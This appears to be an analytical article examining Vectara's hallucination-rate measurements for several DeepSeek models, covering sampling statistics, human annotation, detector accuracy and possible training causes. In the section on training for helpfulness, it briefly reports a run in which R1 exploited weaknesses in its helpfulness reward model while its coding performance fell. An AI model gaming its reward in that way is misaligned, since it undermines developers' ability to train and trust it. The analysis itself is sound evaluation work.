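Vectara wrote that both methods reduced V3's hallucination rate, but the reduction is clear only for the step-by-step prompt. That prompt lowered the rate from 3.9% to 1.5%, while R1's reasoning lowered it to 3.3%. Neither new rate fits a set of 831 summaries, where, for example, 27 flagged summaries would be 3.2% and 28 would be 3.4%. Vectara may have used the full set of about a thousand documents. If so, the drop to 1.5% is about three times its standard error of 0.8 points, but the drop to 3.3% is smaller than its standard error of 0.9 points. R1's own rate is 11 points higher than the rate for V3 with R1's reasoning, a difference far too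 large to be chance.

The 1.5% rate is also evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes summaries less faithful, since writing out some steps first seems to have helped V3. But Vectara published none of these outputs, so it is unclear what the steps contained or whether HHEM scored only the summary that followed them.

The experiment does not rule out that R1's training affects how it writes the final summary. V3 received R1's reasoning as part of a prompt and could leave out any detail that was not in the passage. R1 continues directly from its own reasoning, as DeepSeek trained it to do, and may add details when it writes the summary, regardless of what the reasoning contains. The reasoning may also contribute to hallucinations, but only when R1 itself writes the summary.

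Vectara did not report two tests that would help separate these possibilities: R1 summarizing without any reasoning, and R1 summarizing with V3's reasoning. If R1's rate stayed near 14% in both, its training would be the likely cause. If the rate fell to about 4%, R1's reasoning would matter after all, at least in combination with how it writes answers.

Another approach would be to read R1's chains of thought, which Vectara already had, to see whether a detail such as the country of a television show appeared in the reasoning or only in the summary. Vectara did not report this.

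Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, call a conflict between a model's reasoning and its answer a "think-answer mismatch". In one of their examples, a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the band Red Hot Peppers in its reasoning, but named Fred Hager in its answer. Mismatches appeared in only 1.0% of the wrong answers from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which, like R1, was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues did not count mismatches for R1, and their questions came without a source document, so mismatches could be more or less common in R1's summaries.

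DeepSeek tried to prevent mismatches between reasoning and answers in at least one part of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a prompt for turning a chain of thought into a readable mathematical solution, with instructions to stay faithful to the reasoning and add no new steps. Those instructions would not stop a detail that R1 had already added in its reasoning from reaching the answer.

### What five annotators found

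Vectara then randomly selected 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five human annotators read both summaries of each article and decided whether they contained hallucinations and whether these were benign.

| Model | Summaries | Hallucinated | Benign | Non-benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 50 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

About 72% of R1's hallucinated summaries were benign, compared with 37% of V3's. The sample is small, but this difference is about 2.7 times its standard error. The two models had nearly the same number of non-benign hallucinations, so R1's extra hallucinations in these pairs were almost entirely benign.

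Vectara's published examples include R1's summary of the Ashbourne passage, a passage for which PaLM had invented an estimated value of £100,000. In R1's one-sentence summary, the police discover "an elaborate cannabis grow house". The warehouse, the day, the arrest and the man's age all match the passage. Only "cannabis" is unsupported, though Vectara confirms that it is correct. R1 gave no estimate of the plants' value, and its summary is much better than PaLM's, but each counts as one hallucinated summary on the leaderboard.

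The passage opens with "The plants" as if the reader already knew which plants, so it seems to come from the middle of a longer news report. R1 added the missing details. Another example gives case numbers "as of 14 March" for an unnamed disease, which R1 identified as COVID-19. Short excerpts like these leave out context that R1 can fill in, so it might add less when summarizing complete articles.

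Two other examples show how hard it can be to classify a summary:

- A 13-word passage names the hosts of *Weekly Idol*, which it calls a show. R1 described it as "a South Korean television show". Vectara lists "South Korean" as the hallucination, but the passage doesn't mention television either.
- Another 13-word passage gives the release date of *Rio 2*, the sequel to the 2011 film *Rio*. R1 called *Rio* an "animated" film, which is the addition that Vectara points out. It also changed "released" to "premiered". A film's premiere often takes place before its general release, so this change could introduce an error.

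An annotator who noticed only "animated" would call the *Rio* summary benign, but one who took "premiered" literally might not. Vectara did not report how often its annotators agreed, how it combined their verdicts, or whether they knew which model wrote each summary.

### Why the counts do not apply to the whole test

The sample contains only articles on which HHEM's verdicts differed, so the near tie of 13 to 12 cannot show that R1 makes as few serious errors as V3.

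These articles are unusual. In January, HHEM flagged 119 of R1's summaries and 32 of V3's, so it flagged only one model's summary for between 87 and 151 articles, depending on how often it flagged both. In at least 79% of these, the flagged summary was R1's. Most articles in the sample were therefore selected because HHEM had flagged R1's summary and passed V3's.

The annotated pairs don't show which model had more non-benign hallucinations across all 831 articles, because no one checked the roughly 700 articles on which HHEM passed both models. If HHEM's verdicts differed on 113 articles, and non-benign hallucinations were as common in those 113 as in the annotated sample, R1 would have them in about 29 articles and V3 in about 27. If R1 also had them in 3% of the other 718 articles and V3 in 1%, the totals would be about 51 for R1 and 34 for V3. If those two percentages were reversed, V3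 would have the higher total.

The same selection affects the benign share. If an article is confusing enough to mislead both models, HHEM may flag both summaries, which excludes the article from the sample. An article missing one obvious detail is included when R1 supplies that detail and V3 leaves it out. Vectara acknowledged that its method of choosing pairs may have inflated R1's benign share.

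At least 87 of the 119 flagged summaries behind R1's 14.3% come from the kind of article that Vectara sampled. If the benign share is about the same for the others, roughly 10 of the 14.3 percentage points are benign and 4 are not. Because this estimate rests on only 46 hallucinated summaries, the non-benign part could be anywhere from about 2 to 6 points. The sample contains too few flagged V3 summaries for a similar estimate.

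### HHEM, the LLM judges and the annotators

Vectara also used the annotated summaries to compare HHEM with three kinds of LLM judge. The simplest was asked only whether the summary contained hallucinations. Another reasoned step by step, using the prompt from Google's FACTS method. The third used a modified version of that prompt, which told it to analyze the summary sentence by sentence.

The table below gives the share of summaries on which each method agreed with the annotators. The last two rows, calculated from the annotators' counts, show how often two rules that ignore the text would have agreed with them.

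| Method | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| LLM judge, simple question | 14% | 63% |
| LLM judge, FACTS prompt | 17% | 67% |
| LLM judge, sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |
| Mark every summary as hallucinated | 92% | 38% |
| Mark every summary as faithful | 8% | 62% |

Vectara concluded that HHEM is particularly good at catching benign hallucinations and recommended it over LLM judges. Of the four methods, HHEM agreed with the annotators most often on both models. But 46 of the 50 R1 summaries were hallucinated, so marking all 50 as hallucinated would have agreed with the annotators more often than HHEM did.

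HHEM agreed with the annotators on 35 of 50 V3 summaries. Marking every summary as free of hallucinations would have produced 31 agreements, so the difference of four is weak evidence that HHEM can detect hallucinations in V3's summaries.

Across both models, marking every R1 summary as hallucinated and every V3 summary as faithful gives 46 + 31 = 77 correct verdicts out of 100. HHEM did only slightly better, with 79, and the sentence-by-sentence judge did worse, with 70.

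The sample does contain good news about HHEM's flags. Vectara chose pairs in which HHEM had flagged exactly one summary, so it flagged 50 of the 100. The annotators found 65 hallucinated and 35 faithful. If f is the number of faithful summaries that HHEM wrongly flagged, it was right about 50 − f of the flagged summaries and 35 − f of the others:

(50 − f) + (35 − f) = 79, so f = 3

The annotators found unsupported content in 47 of the 50 R1 summaries that HHEM flagged, so false alarms are not the main reason for R1's high rate. HHEM also missed 18 of the 65 summaries that the annotators judged to be hallucinated.

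Most of the hallucinations that HHEM missed were V3's. Applying the same arithmetic to each model separately shows that HHEM missed 12 to 15 of V3's 19 hallucinations, or nearly a third of the V3 summaries it had passed in this sample. If this share holds across all the articles on which HHEM flagged only R1, V3's true rate on the leaderboard is at least about 7%, instead of 3.9%. R1's rate would change less, so correcting for these articles alone would reduce the ratio of R1's rate to V3's from nearly four to about two. Hallucinations that HHEM missed on the remaining articles would change both rates again.

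The simple LLM judge and the one with the FACTS prompt passed almost all of R1's summaries. Vectara attributed this to the judges' difficulty with benign hallucinations, but they also missed non-benign ones. The simple judge agreed with the annotators on 7 of R1's 50 summaries, so it missed at least 6 of the 13 non-benign hallucinations. In January, LLM judges gave R1 hallucination rates of 3% to 4.4%, close to the estimate of 4 points for its non-benign hallucinations, but they did not necessarily identify the right summaries.

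The results depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Checking each sentence raised agreement on R1's summaries from 17% to 78%, while agreement on V3's fell from 67% to 62%. Vectara suggested that the sentence-by-sentence judge can be too harsh. It did not name the language models behind the three judges. Some of the percentages, such as 17% and 63%, cannot come from a single set of verdicts on 50 summaries, so they are probably averages over several models or runs.

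The way Vectara chose the pairs also complicates the comparison. Because HHEM's verdicts differed within each pair, HHEM was certain to flag half of the summaries, while the LLM judges could pass nearly all of them. Most of the summaries in the sample were hallucinated, so this favored HHEM. If Vectara had instead chosen pairs on which an LLM judge's verdicts differed, that judge would also have flagged half. A fair comparison needs articles chosen without regard to any judge's verdict.

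As further evidence for HHEM, Vectara calculated how strongly HHEM's score would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent each word in the *Rio*, Ashbourne and COVID-19 examples. The most influential word in the *Rio* example was "animated", and Vectara reported that HHEM picked out the benign addition in all three. This suggests that HHEM was reacting to the right words, at least in these three examples, which Vectara selected.

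### Possible causes of the additions

Vectara proposed that R1 "overhelps" by adding information that seems relevant, even when the prompt tells it to use only the passage. This fits the published examples and the high share of benign hallucinations. It also fits the result of the transplant, if the tendency affects how R1 writes its answers. But it doesn't explain where the tendency comes from. Vectara wrote that it could "only hypothesize" about that and suggested R1's training as a possible source.

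#### Training for helpfulness

DeepSeek's account of the training offers some support. *DeepSeek-R1* includes the instructions V3 followed when comparing answers for the helpfulness reward. They tell V3 to identify any "missing important information" that would be beneficial to include. An answer that identifies *Weekly Idol* as South Korean could score higher as a result. The instructions don't tell V3 to check an answer against a supplied document.

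Under the same instructions, the judge should also favor concise answers that follow the user's request, and prefer asking the user a question to answering based on assumptions. A judge that applied them carefully could penalize "cannabis" as an assumption. The instructions leave room for forbidden additions but do not clearly reward them.

During R1's last training stage, which included the helpfulness reward, its benchmark results changed most on preference tests. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of DeepSeek's paper published in *Nature*, gives results for each stage. R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model picks the better of two answers, and from 78.1 to 83.3 on IF-Eval, which checks whether answers follow explicit format instructions.

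*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished R1 scored well above V3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 (87.6 against 70.0) but slightly below it on IF-Eval (83.3 against 86.1). These results are consistent with the overhelping hypothesis, under which R1 would please judges more but follow instructions slightly less. However, IF-Eval does not test whether a model keeps to a source text, and R1's IF-Eval score improved during the suspected training stage.

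DeepSeek also observed that in one training run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell. The reward model therefore had weaknesses that R1 could exploit, though this run doesn't establish whether it gave higher scores to responses with added facts.

V3 is the main difficulty for this explanation. DeepSeek trained it with similar preference data, yet it adds far fewer details. The helpfulness reward could still be responsible if it had a stronger effect in R1's training or acted together with something V3's training lacked.

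One possible cause is how DeepSeek trained R1 to reason about ordinary requests. For part of the training data, DeepSeek wanted chains of thought that considered the user's whole situation, including "unstated needs". A model trained this way may add details that a reader might want, such as the kind of plants the police found. The transplant weakens this idea, because V3 did not add such details when it was given R1's reasoning. The training would have to affect R1's final answers while leaving little in its reasoning that would lead V3 to do the same.

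Testing R1-Zero could help narrow down the cause. DeepSeek has released this model, which never went through the helpfulness stage, but Vectara's leaderboard does not include it. If R1-Zero added as many details as R1, the helpfulness reward could not be the main cause. A low rate of added details would suggest that the later training stages were responsible, though R1-Zero's poor readability would make the comparison less reliable. DeepSeek could also test the intermediate versions of R1 that it saved after each stage.

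#### Forgetting and factual errors

The forgetting that Laura Perez-Beltrachini described in The New York Times is another possible cause. It is a reasonable worry because about three quarters of the examples in R1's second round of supervised fine-tuning were mathematics or programming. Yao and colleagues looked for a simple version of this effect in other models by measuring how much post-training had changed their parameters. GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose parameters had changed the most, had become better at factual questions, while two models that had changed less had become worse on average. The size of the change alone therefore predicts hallucination poorly, but this does not rule out forgetting in R1.

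Tests of factual knowledge give another reason to doubt that overhelping is a complete explanation. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a study of long answers to factual questions, found that R1 was less accurate than V3 while giving less detail. These errors therefore cannot come from a tendency to tell the user more. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) likewise found that R1 gave more untruthful answers or false judgments than V3 on three other benchmarks.

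R1 does better than V3 on short factual questions. Yao and colleagues found that R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 23.8% for V3. On TriviaQA, the figures were 79.0% and 76.8%. R1 evidently has the knowledge to make correct additions. These tests supply no source text, so they show only that R1's factual errors may have their own causes.

#### Temperature and prompt format

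Vectara's settings might also have put R1 at a disadvantage. The leaderboard's usual temperature is 0, below the 0.6 that DeepSeek recommends to prevent endless repetition or incoherent output. DeepSeek had found that always choosing the most likely token, as a model does at temperature 0, made long reasoning more repetitive.

R1 probably never ran at temperature 0, however, which DeepSeek warns against, because DeepSeek's online service ignores the temperature setting. Soon after R1's release, the service may instead have rejected requests that set a temperature, as a user of the programming tool Cursor reported in *DeepSeek Reasoner Model Fails Due to Unsupported `temperature` Parameter*.

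Another problem is that V3 ran at temperature 0, while R1 sampled its words with some randomness. Vectara could have checked the effect by running V3 at 0.6. Still, randomness seems unlikely to explain most of R1's additions. It makes less probable words more likely to appear, but "South Korean" is already a highly probable description of *Weekly Idol* for a model that has learned about the show.

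DeepSeek also advises against using a system prompt, a separate message that sets general rules for a conversation, and recommends putting all instructions in the user's message. If Vectara had put its rule about using only the passage in a system prompt, R1 might have given the rule less weight. Vectara shows its prompt as a single text ending with the passage, which suggests that it followed this advice, but it does not state which kind of message it used. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that worked examples consistently make R1 perform worse, and Vectara's prompt contains none.

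Vectara could have tested a stricter prompt that explicitly told R1 not to add nationalities, names or background facts. A sharp drop in its hallucination rate would have shown that R1 had interpreted the original instruction more loosely than V3 had. If R1 had still added such details, the loose wording of the original prompt could not have been the reason.

### True additions and the user's instructions

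When R1 writes "cannabis", it breaks the instruction to use only the passage, even though the word is correct. The benign additions are therefore best understood as failures to follow instructions rather than as evidence that R1 has its facts wrong.

They are still somewhat misleading, because a reader normally takes a summary as an account of what the source contains. The sentence about the "cannabis grow house" is true of the events in Ashbourne, but it implies that the passage identified the plants, which it did not. Calling this dishonest would be a stronger claim, because dishonesty usually involves intending to mislead, or at least being aware of doing so. R1's chains of thought might show whether it had detected that the word "cannabis" was missing from the passage, but Vectara did not publish them.

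The addition does no harm to someone who wants a quick idea of the news, and it saves them a moment's thought. It matters more when the source has a special status, such as a police statement made before a laboratory has tested the plants. If a lawyer asks for a summary of that statement, whether the police had identified the plants as cannabis at that point could be important. A summary that added the identification would be wrong about this, even if the test later confirmed that the plants were cannabis.

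Additions from a model's own knowledge are also risky when that knowledge is out of date. If a company's internal memo mentions "the chief executive" without a name, a model may add the name of someone who has since left. This would be the same kind of addition as "South Korean", but it would be false, and the reader couldn't tell from the summary's wording.

Users cannot tell the two kinds of addition apart without checking the source, which a summary is supposed to spare them. In Vectara's sample, 13 of R1's 50 summaries contained hallucinations that the annotators did not consider benign. Vectara advised that R1 might not be the best choice for retrieval-augmented generation until DeepSeek had dealt with the problem. That is sensible advice for systems whose answers must match a set of documents, although V3 had 12 such summaries in the same sample.

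## March to May 2025: V3-0324 scores worse and R1-0528 scores better

DeepSeek updated its chat model in March 2025 and its reasoning model in May, naming the new versions V3-0324 and R1-0528 after their release dates. Vectara ran both on its original test set and scored them with HHEM-2.1, as it had in January, so the new rates are comparable with the old ones. The chat model's hallucination rate doubled, and the reasoning model's fell by nearly half.

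### The March update of the chat model

V3-0324 has a hallucination rate of 8.0%, compared with 3.9% for V3. Like V3, it answers without a chain of thought. Its summaries average 78.9 words, about nine fewer than V3's, so the higher rate does not come from longer summaries. The short average also makes it unlikely that V3-0324 was writing out reasoning steps in its answers.

The difference of 4.1 points is about three and a half times its standard error of 1.2 points, too large to attribute to the choice of articles. The 8.0% rate cannot be a share of exactly 831 summaries, because 66 flagged summaries would be 7.9% and 67 would be 8.1%. GPT-4o's 1.5% doesn't match a whole number of summaries out of 831 either. Vectara may have calculated some rates on a somewhat different number of documents from the 831 it describes, which would hardly change the standard errors.

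Most of the improvements that DeepSeek announced for V3-0324 were unrelated to summarization. In its *Change Log*, which lists updates to its online service, DeepSeek first reported gains in reasoning. The model's score rose from 59.1 to 68.4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 39.6 to 59.4 on AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also listed better-looking web pages, improved translation and more detailed reports from Chinese web searches. It described the model's Chinese writing as "Aligned with the R1 writing style" and better in medium-length and long texts. Neither the log nor DeepSeek's brief release note (DeepSeek, 2025) mentions hallucination in V3-0324.

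The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan added a detail about the training. According to 新智元's *暴击GPT-4.5,DeepSeek-V3-0324官方报告出炉!系统提示、最佳温度全放出*, the new version borrows reinforcement learning techniques from R1.

V3-0324 could have picked up R1's habit of supplying missing context through the techniques or the writing style it borrowed from R1. The evidence is circumstantial. DeepSeek listed the style change under Chinese writing, while Vectara's articles are in English, and a habit learned in one language may not carry over to the other. DeepSeek also made several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell from the change log which of them raised the hallucination rate.

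Even so, the result is evidence that reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap between R1 and V3. V3-0324 writes no chain of thought, yet its rate is about double V3's and about two fifths of the way from V3's to R1's. Vectara's transplant experiment had already shown that the text of R1's reasoning was not enough to make V3 hallucinate more. R1's rate is still 6.3 points higher than V3-0324's, about four standard errors, so R1's reasoning could account for some of that difference.

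The true increase may be smaller than the measured one, because HHEM may have caught a larger share of V3-0324's hallucinations than of V3's. In the sample that Vectara's annotators checked, HHEM missed at least 12 of V3's 19 hallucinated summaries but hardly any of R1's. If V3-0324 had started adding the kinds of details that R1 added, such as a nationality or a year, HHEM would have flagged more of its summaries even if its true hallucination rate had risen only a little. Vectara did not publish a human check of V3-0324, so it is also unknown how many of the model's additions were benign.

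From 24 March, programs that requested "deepseek-chat" received V3-0324 instead of V3 without any change to their code. In the release note, DeepSeek recommended the chat model for tasks that do not need complex reasoning, which would include most summaries of news articles.

V3-0324, DeepSeek's newest chat model, was on Vectara's leaderboard by 29 April, before The New York Times published its article on hallucinations in reasoning models. The model had a higher hallucination rate than OpenAI's o3, one of the article's examples.

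### DeepSeek's claim for R1-0528

DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May and wrote in the change log that it had "significantly suppressed" the hallucination problems of the older R1. In the model card for *DeepSeek-R1-0528* on Hugging Face, the description that accompanies the downloadable model, DeepSeek also claims "a reduced hallucination rate". Neither text gives a number.

The number came from a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. According to the news site GDN Online, DeepSeek said there that the rate had fallen by "about 45-50%" in tasks such as rewriting and summarizing. Other accounts also list reading comprehension, including Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* and *新版 DeepSeek-R1-0528 对比旧版区别在哪?* ("How does the new DeepSeek-R1-0528 differ from the old version?"), a Chinese article by 302.AI, a company that sells access to many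 AI models. The 302.AI article uses the phrase "scenarios such as", which leaves open whether DeepSeek measured any other tasks.

None of these accounts includes a test set, a judge or a starting rate. DeepSeek had published a detailed paper with R1 in January, but GDN Online noted that this update initially came with few details.

It is also unclear what DeepSeek counted as a hallucination. GDN Online defines the word as false or misleading output. Vectara's leaderboard counts calling the plants in the Ashbourne grow house cannabis as a hallucination, but GDN Online's definition would not, because the statement was true.

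The prompt also matters. Vectara tells each model to use only the passage, but the template that DeepSeek recommends for uploaded files contains only the file's name, its contents and the user's question, according to the model card on Hugging Face. DeepSeek's template for web searches is more specific, but it allows the model to add one or two related sentences "to enrich the content" when a factual answer is very short. If DeepSeek measured hallucinations with prompts like these, it may have accepted additions that Vectara's prompt forbids.

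### Checking the claim on Vectara's test

On Vectara's original test set, R1-0528 has a hallucination rate of 7.7%, down from 14.3% for R1. The relative reduction is:

1 − 7.7 / 14.3 = 0.46, or 46%

This is within the range that DeepSeek gave. Chance could still have moved the figure a good deal in either direction. With 831 articles, the two rates correspond to 64 and 119 flagged summaries. The uncertainty of a ratio is easier to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equally large changes. If p₁ is R1's rate, p₂ is R1-0528's and the two are independent, then:

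standard error of ln(p₂ / p₁) = sqrt((1 − p₁) / (n p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n p₂))

The ratio of the rates is 64 / 119, or 0.54, and the standard error of its logarithm is about 0.147. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the log scale and converting back gives a range from 0.40 to 0.72, so the reduction could be from about 28% to 60%.

Both versions summarized the same articles, which might narrow the interval. It would be narrowest, at about 36% to 54%, if all 64 articles on which R1-0528 failed were among the 119 on which R1 had failed. Vectara's published rates do not show how many articles both versions failed on.

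The test therefore confirms a large improvement but not DeepSeek's exact figures. A reduction of 45% to 50% from R1's 119 flagged summaries would leave 60 to 65, and Vectara found 64. But the standard error of R1-0528's count is about eight summaries, so even if DeepSeek's claim were exactly right, a different selection of articles could easily have put the count outside that range. For the same reason, the close agreement is little evidence that DeepSeek used a test like Vectara's.

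It is harder to tell whether the improvement removed the errors that matter most to readers. Vectara's annotated sample suggests that, roughly, 10 of the original R1's 14.3 percentage points were benign additions and 4 were not. R1-0528's rate was 6.6 points lower. That entire drop could have come from leaving out harmless details such as "South Korean", with non-benign hallucinations still at about 4 points. If both kinds fell in proportion, about 2 points of non-benign hallucinations would remain. To find out which is closer to the truth, people would have to read R1-0528's summaries, as Vectara's annotators did for R1.

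R1-0528's hallucination rate is also about twice V3's, at 7.7% against 3.9%, and the 3.8-point difference is more than three times its standard error. On this evidence, someone who had followed Vectara's advice to avoid R1 for retrieval-augmented generation and had kept a downloaded copy of V3 had no reason to switch to R1-0528.

DeepSeek had advised against using system prompts with R1, but R1-0528 supports them. If Vectara used one, that change alone might have made R1-0528 better than R1 at following the rule to use only the passage, but Vectara probably did not use one.

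### Longer summaries

R1-0528's summaries average 138.9 words, 80% more than R1's 77.1. Only two models on Vectara's August leaderboard wrote longer ones. Vectara does not explain the increase, but other accounts of the update also describe longer output. Global Neighbours reported that DeepSeek had tuned the model to write longer pieces, and 302.AI found that R1-0528's answer to a question about Chinese word meanings was longer than R1's.

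Length matters because one unsupported statement is enough for a summary to fail, and every further sentence is another opportunity to make one. Suppose that a model makes unsupported additions at random, at an average of λ per word. The chance that a summary of L words contains none is e^(−λL), so:

hallucination rate = 1 − e^(−λL)

A model that made 2 additions per 1,000 words would have a hallucination rate of about 14% with 77-word summaries and 24% with 139-word summaries, even though its accuracy per word would be the same.

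The formula can also be turned around to estimate λ from the published rates and lengths:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Average words | Estimated additions per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.9% | 88.2 | 0.45 |
| R1 | 14.3% | 77.1 | 2.00 |
| V3-0324 | 8.0% | 78.9 | 1.06 |
| R1-0528 | 7.7% | 138.9 | 0.58 |

By this measure, R1-0528 improved on R1 by 71% instead of 46% and was not far from V3. With 77-word summaries, its expected hallucination rate would have been about 4.3%.

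These estimates are reliable only if each additional word carries the same risk, but the risk depends on what the additional words contain. A longer summary of a 500-word article can include more of the article's facts, which is fairly safe. But a model that writes at length about one of Vectara's very short documents must repeat itself or add something that isn't in the document. The published averages do not show which documents received the longer summaries.

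Length could also affect the detector. HHEM gives one score to a whole summary, so a single unsupported adjective may lower the score less among 138 supported words than among 76. If so, HHEM would have missed some of R1-0528's hallucinations, and the model's true rate would be higher than 7.7%. This effect would run opposite to the correction in the table, and Vectara's figures don't show which is larger.

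Comparing different models cannot settle whether summary length affects the hallucination rate, because differences in ability and training can easily hide any effect. For example, summaries by Microsoft's WizardLM-2 average 140.8 words, about as long as R1-0528's, but its hallucination rate is 11.7%. A better experiment would be to have R1-0528 summarize the same articles in about 75 words and again in about 140.

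The right measure also depends on the reader. For someone who publishes each summary unedited, the relevant figure is 7.7%, the share of summaries that contain an error, regardless of their length. An editor who checks every sentence may care more about errors per word, but would also have almost twice as much text to check, even though Vectara had asked the model for a concise summary.

### Other before-and-after tests

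302.AI compared the two versions of R1 in the article that repeats DeepSeek's claim. It introduced its hallucination test with the 45% to 50% figure for rewriting, summarizing and reading comprehension, but tested none of these tasks. The test was a single question, with no source text, about which organization established the Golden Star Trophy for the year's best player of the video game "Shadow Fight". The trophy does not exist.

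Both versions of R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the false premise in the question, while OpenAI's o3 gave a wrong answer. R1-0528's reply differed from the old one mainly by adding a section on the lack of official sources for the prize. From this and two questions on word meaning and logic, 302.AI concluded that R1-0528 showed no obvious improvement in these areas apart from some added detail.

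That conclusion is compatible with DeepSeek's claim. R1 had already passed the only question about hallucination, so R1-0528 could not have done better on it. A single question also could not show a drop in hallucination rate from 14% to 8%, because both versions would most likely have passed it even if it had been a summarization task.

Although R1-0528 summarized documents more faithfully than R1, it answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly. Its score fell from 30.1% to 27.8%, according to DeepSeek's model card on Hugging Face. The card does not divide the remaining answers into wrong ones and refusals, so the drop could reflect more refusals rather than more false answers. In either case, better recall of facts does not explain the more faithful summaries.

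In the same results, FRAMES is the benchmark closest to a test of reading comprehension. Its questions require information from several documents. R1 scored 82.5 and R1-0528 scored 83.0. FRAMES measures whether the final answer is correct, so a model can become more faithful without scoring much higher on it.

### Reasoning and chat models at the same rate

In January, DeepSeek's reasoning model had a hallucination rate 10.4 percentage points higher than its chat model's. By the end of May, the current reasoning model was at 7.7% and the current chat model at 8.0%. The standard error of that difference is 1.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The two models may still not be equally faithful, since the true difference could be more than two points in either direction.

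The gap closed because R1-0528 improved on R1 by 6.6 points and V3-0324 did worse than V3 by 4.1, so V3-0324's decline accounted for nearly two fifths of the change. R1-0528 still scored 3.8 points worse than the original V3.

The four models also provide a rough test of another explanation, in which the cause is training for reasoning and not the visible chain of thought. This would account for V3-0324, which became better at reasoning problems without writing a chain of thought. The GPQA scores in DeepSeek's change log can serve as an approximate measure of reasoning ability:

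| Model | Chain of thought | GPQA score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | No | 59.1 | 3.9% |
| V3-0324 | No | 68.4 | 8.0% |
| R1 | Yes | 71.5 | 14.3% |
| R1-0528 | Yes | 81.0 | 7.7% |

For the first three models, the hallucination rate rises with the GPQA score. R1-0528 has the highest score of the four but about half of R1's hallucination rate. Training for reasoning may still have raised the rates of V3-0324 and R1, but DeepSeek at least partly reversed the increase without giving up any reasoning ability.

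R1-0528 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that mistakes build up with every step of a model's reasoning. It used an average of 23,000 tokens per question on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 12,000 for R1. If it also reasoned longer about news articles, its summaries should have contained more mistakes. Whether it did is uncertain, because a short passage needs far less thought than a competition problem, and neither DeepSeek nor Vectara published the length of the reasoning behind the summaries.

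How DeepSeek achieved the improvement is unknown. In the model card, DeepSeek attributes the update's overall improvement to more computing power and unspecified "algorithmic optimization mechanisms" in post-training. According to 302.AI's account of the announcement, DeepSeek had optimized the new version specifically to reduce hallucinations. This would fit Vectara's suggestion in January that more careful training might have prevented some of R1's loss of faithfulness. It would also explain how R1-0528 could keep its chain of thought and reason better than R1 while adding less unsupported information to its summaries.

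## July to October 2025: a merged model, V3.1 and V3.2-Exp on the same test

Vectara tested three more models from the DeepSeek family before it retired the original test set in October 2025. The German company TNG Technology Consulting made one of them, R1T2 Chimera, by merging the weights of three DeepSeek models. DeepSeek released the other two, V3.1 and V3.2-Exp. The hallucination rate was 5.5% for both R1T2 Chimera and V3.1, and 4.6% for V3.2-Exp. All three rates are far below R1's 14.3% but above V3's 3.9%.

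### A model merged from R1, R1-0528 and V3-0324

R1, R1-0528 and V3-0324 share one architecture, so every tensor (a large array of model weights) in one of them has a counterpart of the same size in the others. This let TNG Technology Consulting build new models without further training, by copying tensors from one parent or averaging the counterparts from several. TNG's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) confirms that these three models are the parents of R1T2 Chimera.

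Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, explain the method with two parents, R1 and V3-0324. Each merged tensor is a weighted average:

merged tensor = λ × (tensor from R1) + (1 − λ) × (tensor from V3-0324)

Here λ is R1's share, between 0 and 1. The merge can cover the whole model, or cover only some tensors and take the rest unchanged from V3-0324. For example, it can leave out tensors that hardly differ between the parents, or cover only the "routed experts", which are specialized parts of the network. The model selects 8 of 256 routed experts for each token. TNG's first Chimera, from April 2025, took its routed experts entirely from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. It reasoned about as well as R1 with about 40% fewer tokens.

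As R1's share increased, the merged models' scores on mathematics and general questions changed gradually, but chains of thought appeared almost all at once. Klagges and colleagues started every answer with the marker that opens a chain of thought and counted how often the model wrote the closing marker. Models with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually wrote it, and those with a smaller share generally did not. The researchers did not measure hallucination, so it is unknown whether R1's tendency to add unsupported details would change gradually or abruptly with its share.

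For R1T2 Chimera, TNG made finer edits and added R1-0528 as a third parent. The resulting reasoning model writes a chain of thought more consistently than the first Chimera. TNG's paper predates this model, and the model card does not list which tensors came from which parent.

On Vectara's test, R1T2 Chimera has a hallucination rate of 5.5%, an answer rate of 99.6% and an average summary length of 78.6 words. TNG's model card, which the Hugging Face user TVS759 re-uploaded in *DeepSeek-TNG-R1T2-Chimera*, presents this hallucination rate as better than those of all three parent models. It is 8.8 points below R1's, a difference of about six standard errors. It is also 2.5 points below V3-0324's, about two standard errors, and 2.2 points below R1-0528's, which could be due to chance.

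R1T2 Chimera's advantage over R1-0528 may also come entirely from its shorter summaries. If every word is equally likely to introduce an unsupported addition, its hallucination rate and summary length imply about 0.72 additions per 1,000 words, compared with 0.58 for R1-0528.

#### Where the tendency sits in the weights

R1T2 Chimera's measured hallucination rate was 5.5%, below the 7.7% to 14.3% range expected if a merged model's rate were an average of its parents' rates. This suggests that a model can contain some of R1's weights without R1's tendency to add details. That tendency may depend on tensors that TNG left out or diluted, or on a combination of tensors that the merge broke up.

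The result also suggests that the tendency to hallucinate is separable from reasoning ability. R1T2 Chimera scores 77.9 on the science benchmark GPQA, above R1's 71.5, and writes its own chain of thought. DeepSeek had already improved both reasoning and faithfulness with more training in R1-0528. TNG achieved similar improvements by merging the weights of existing models, although one of those models was R1-0528 itself.

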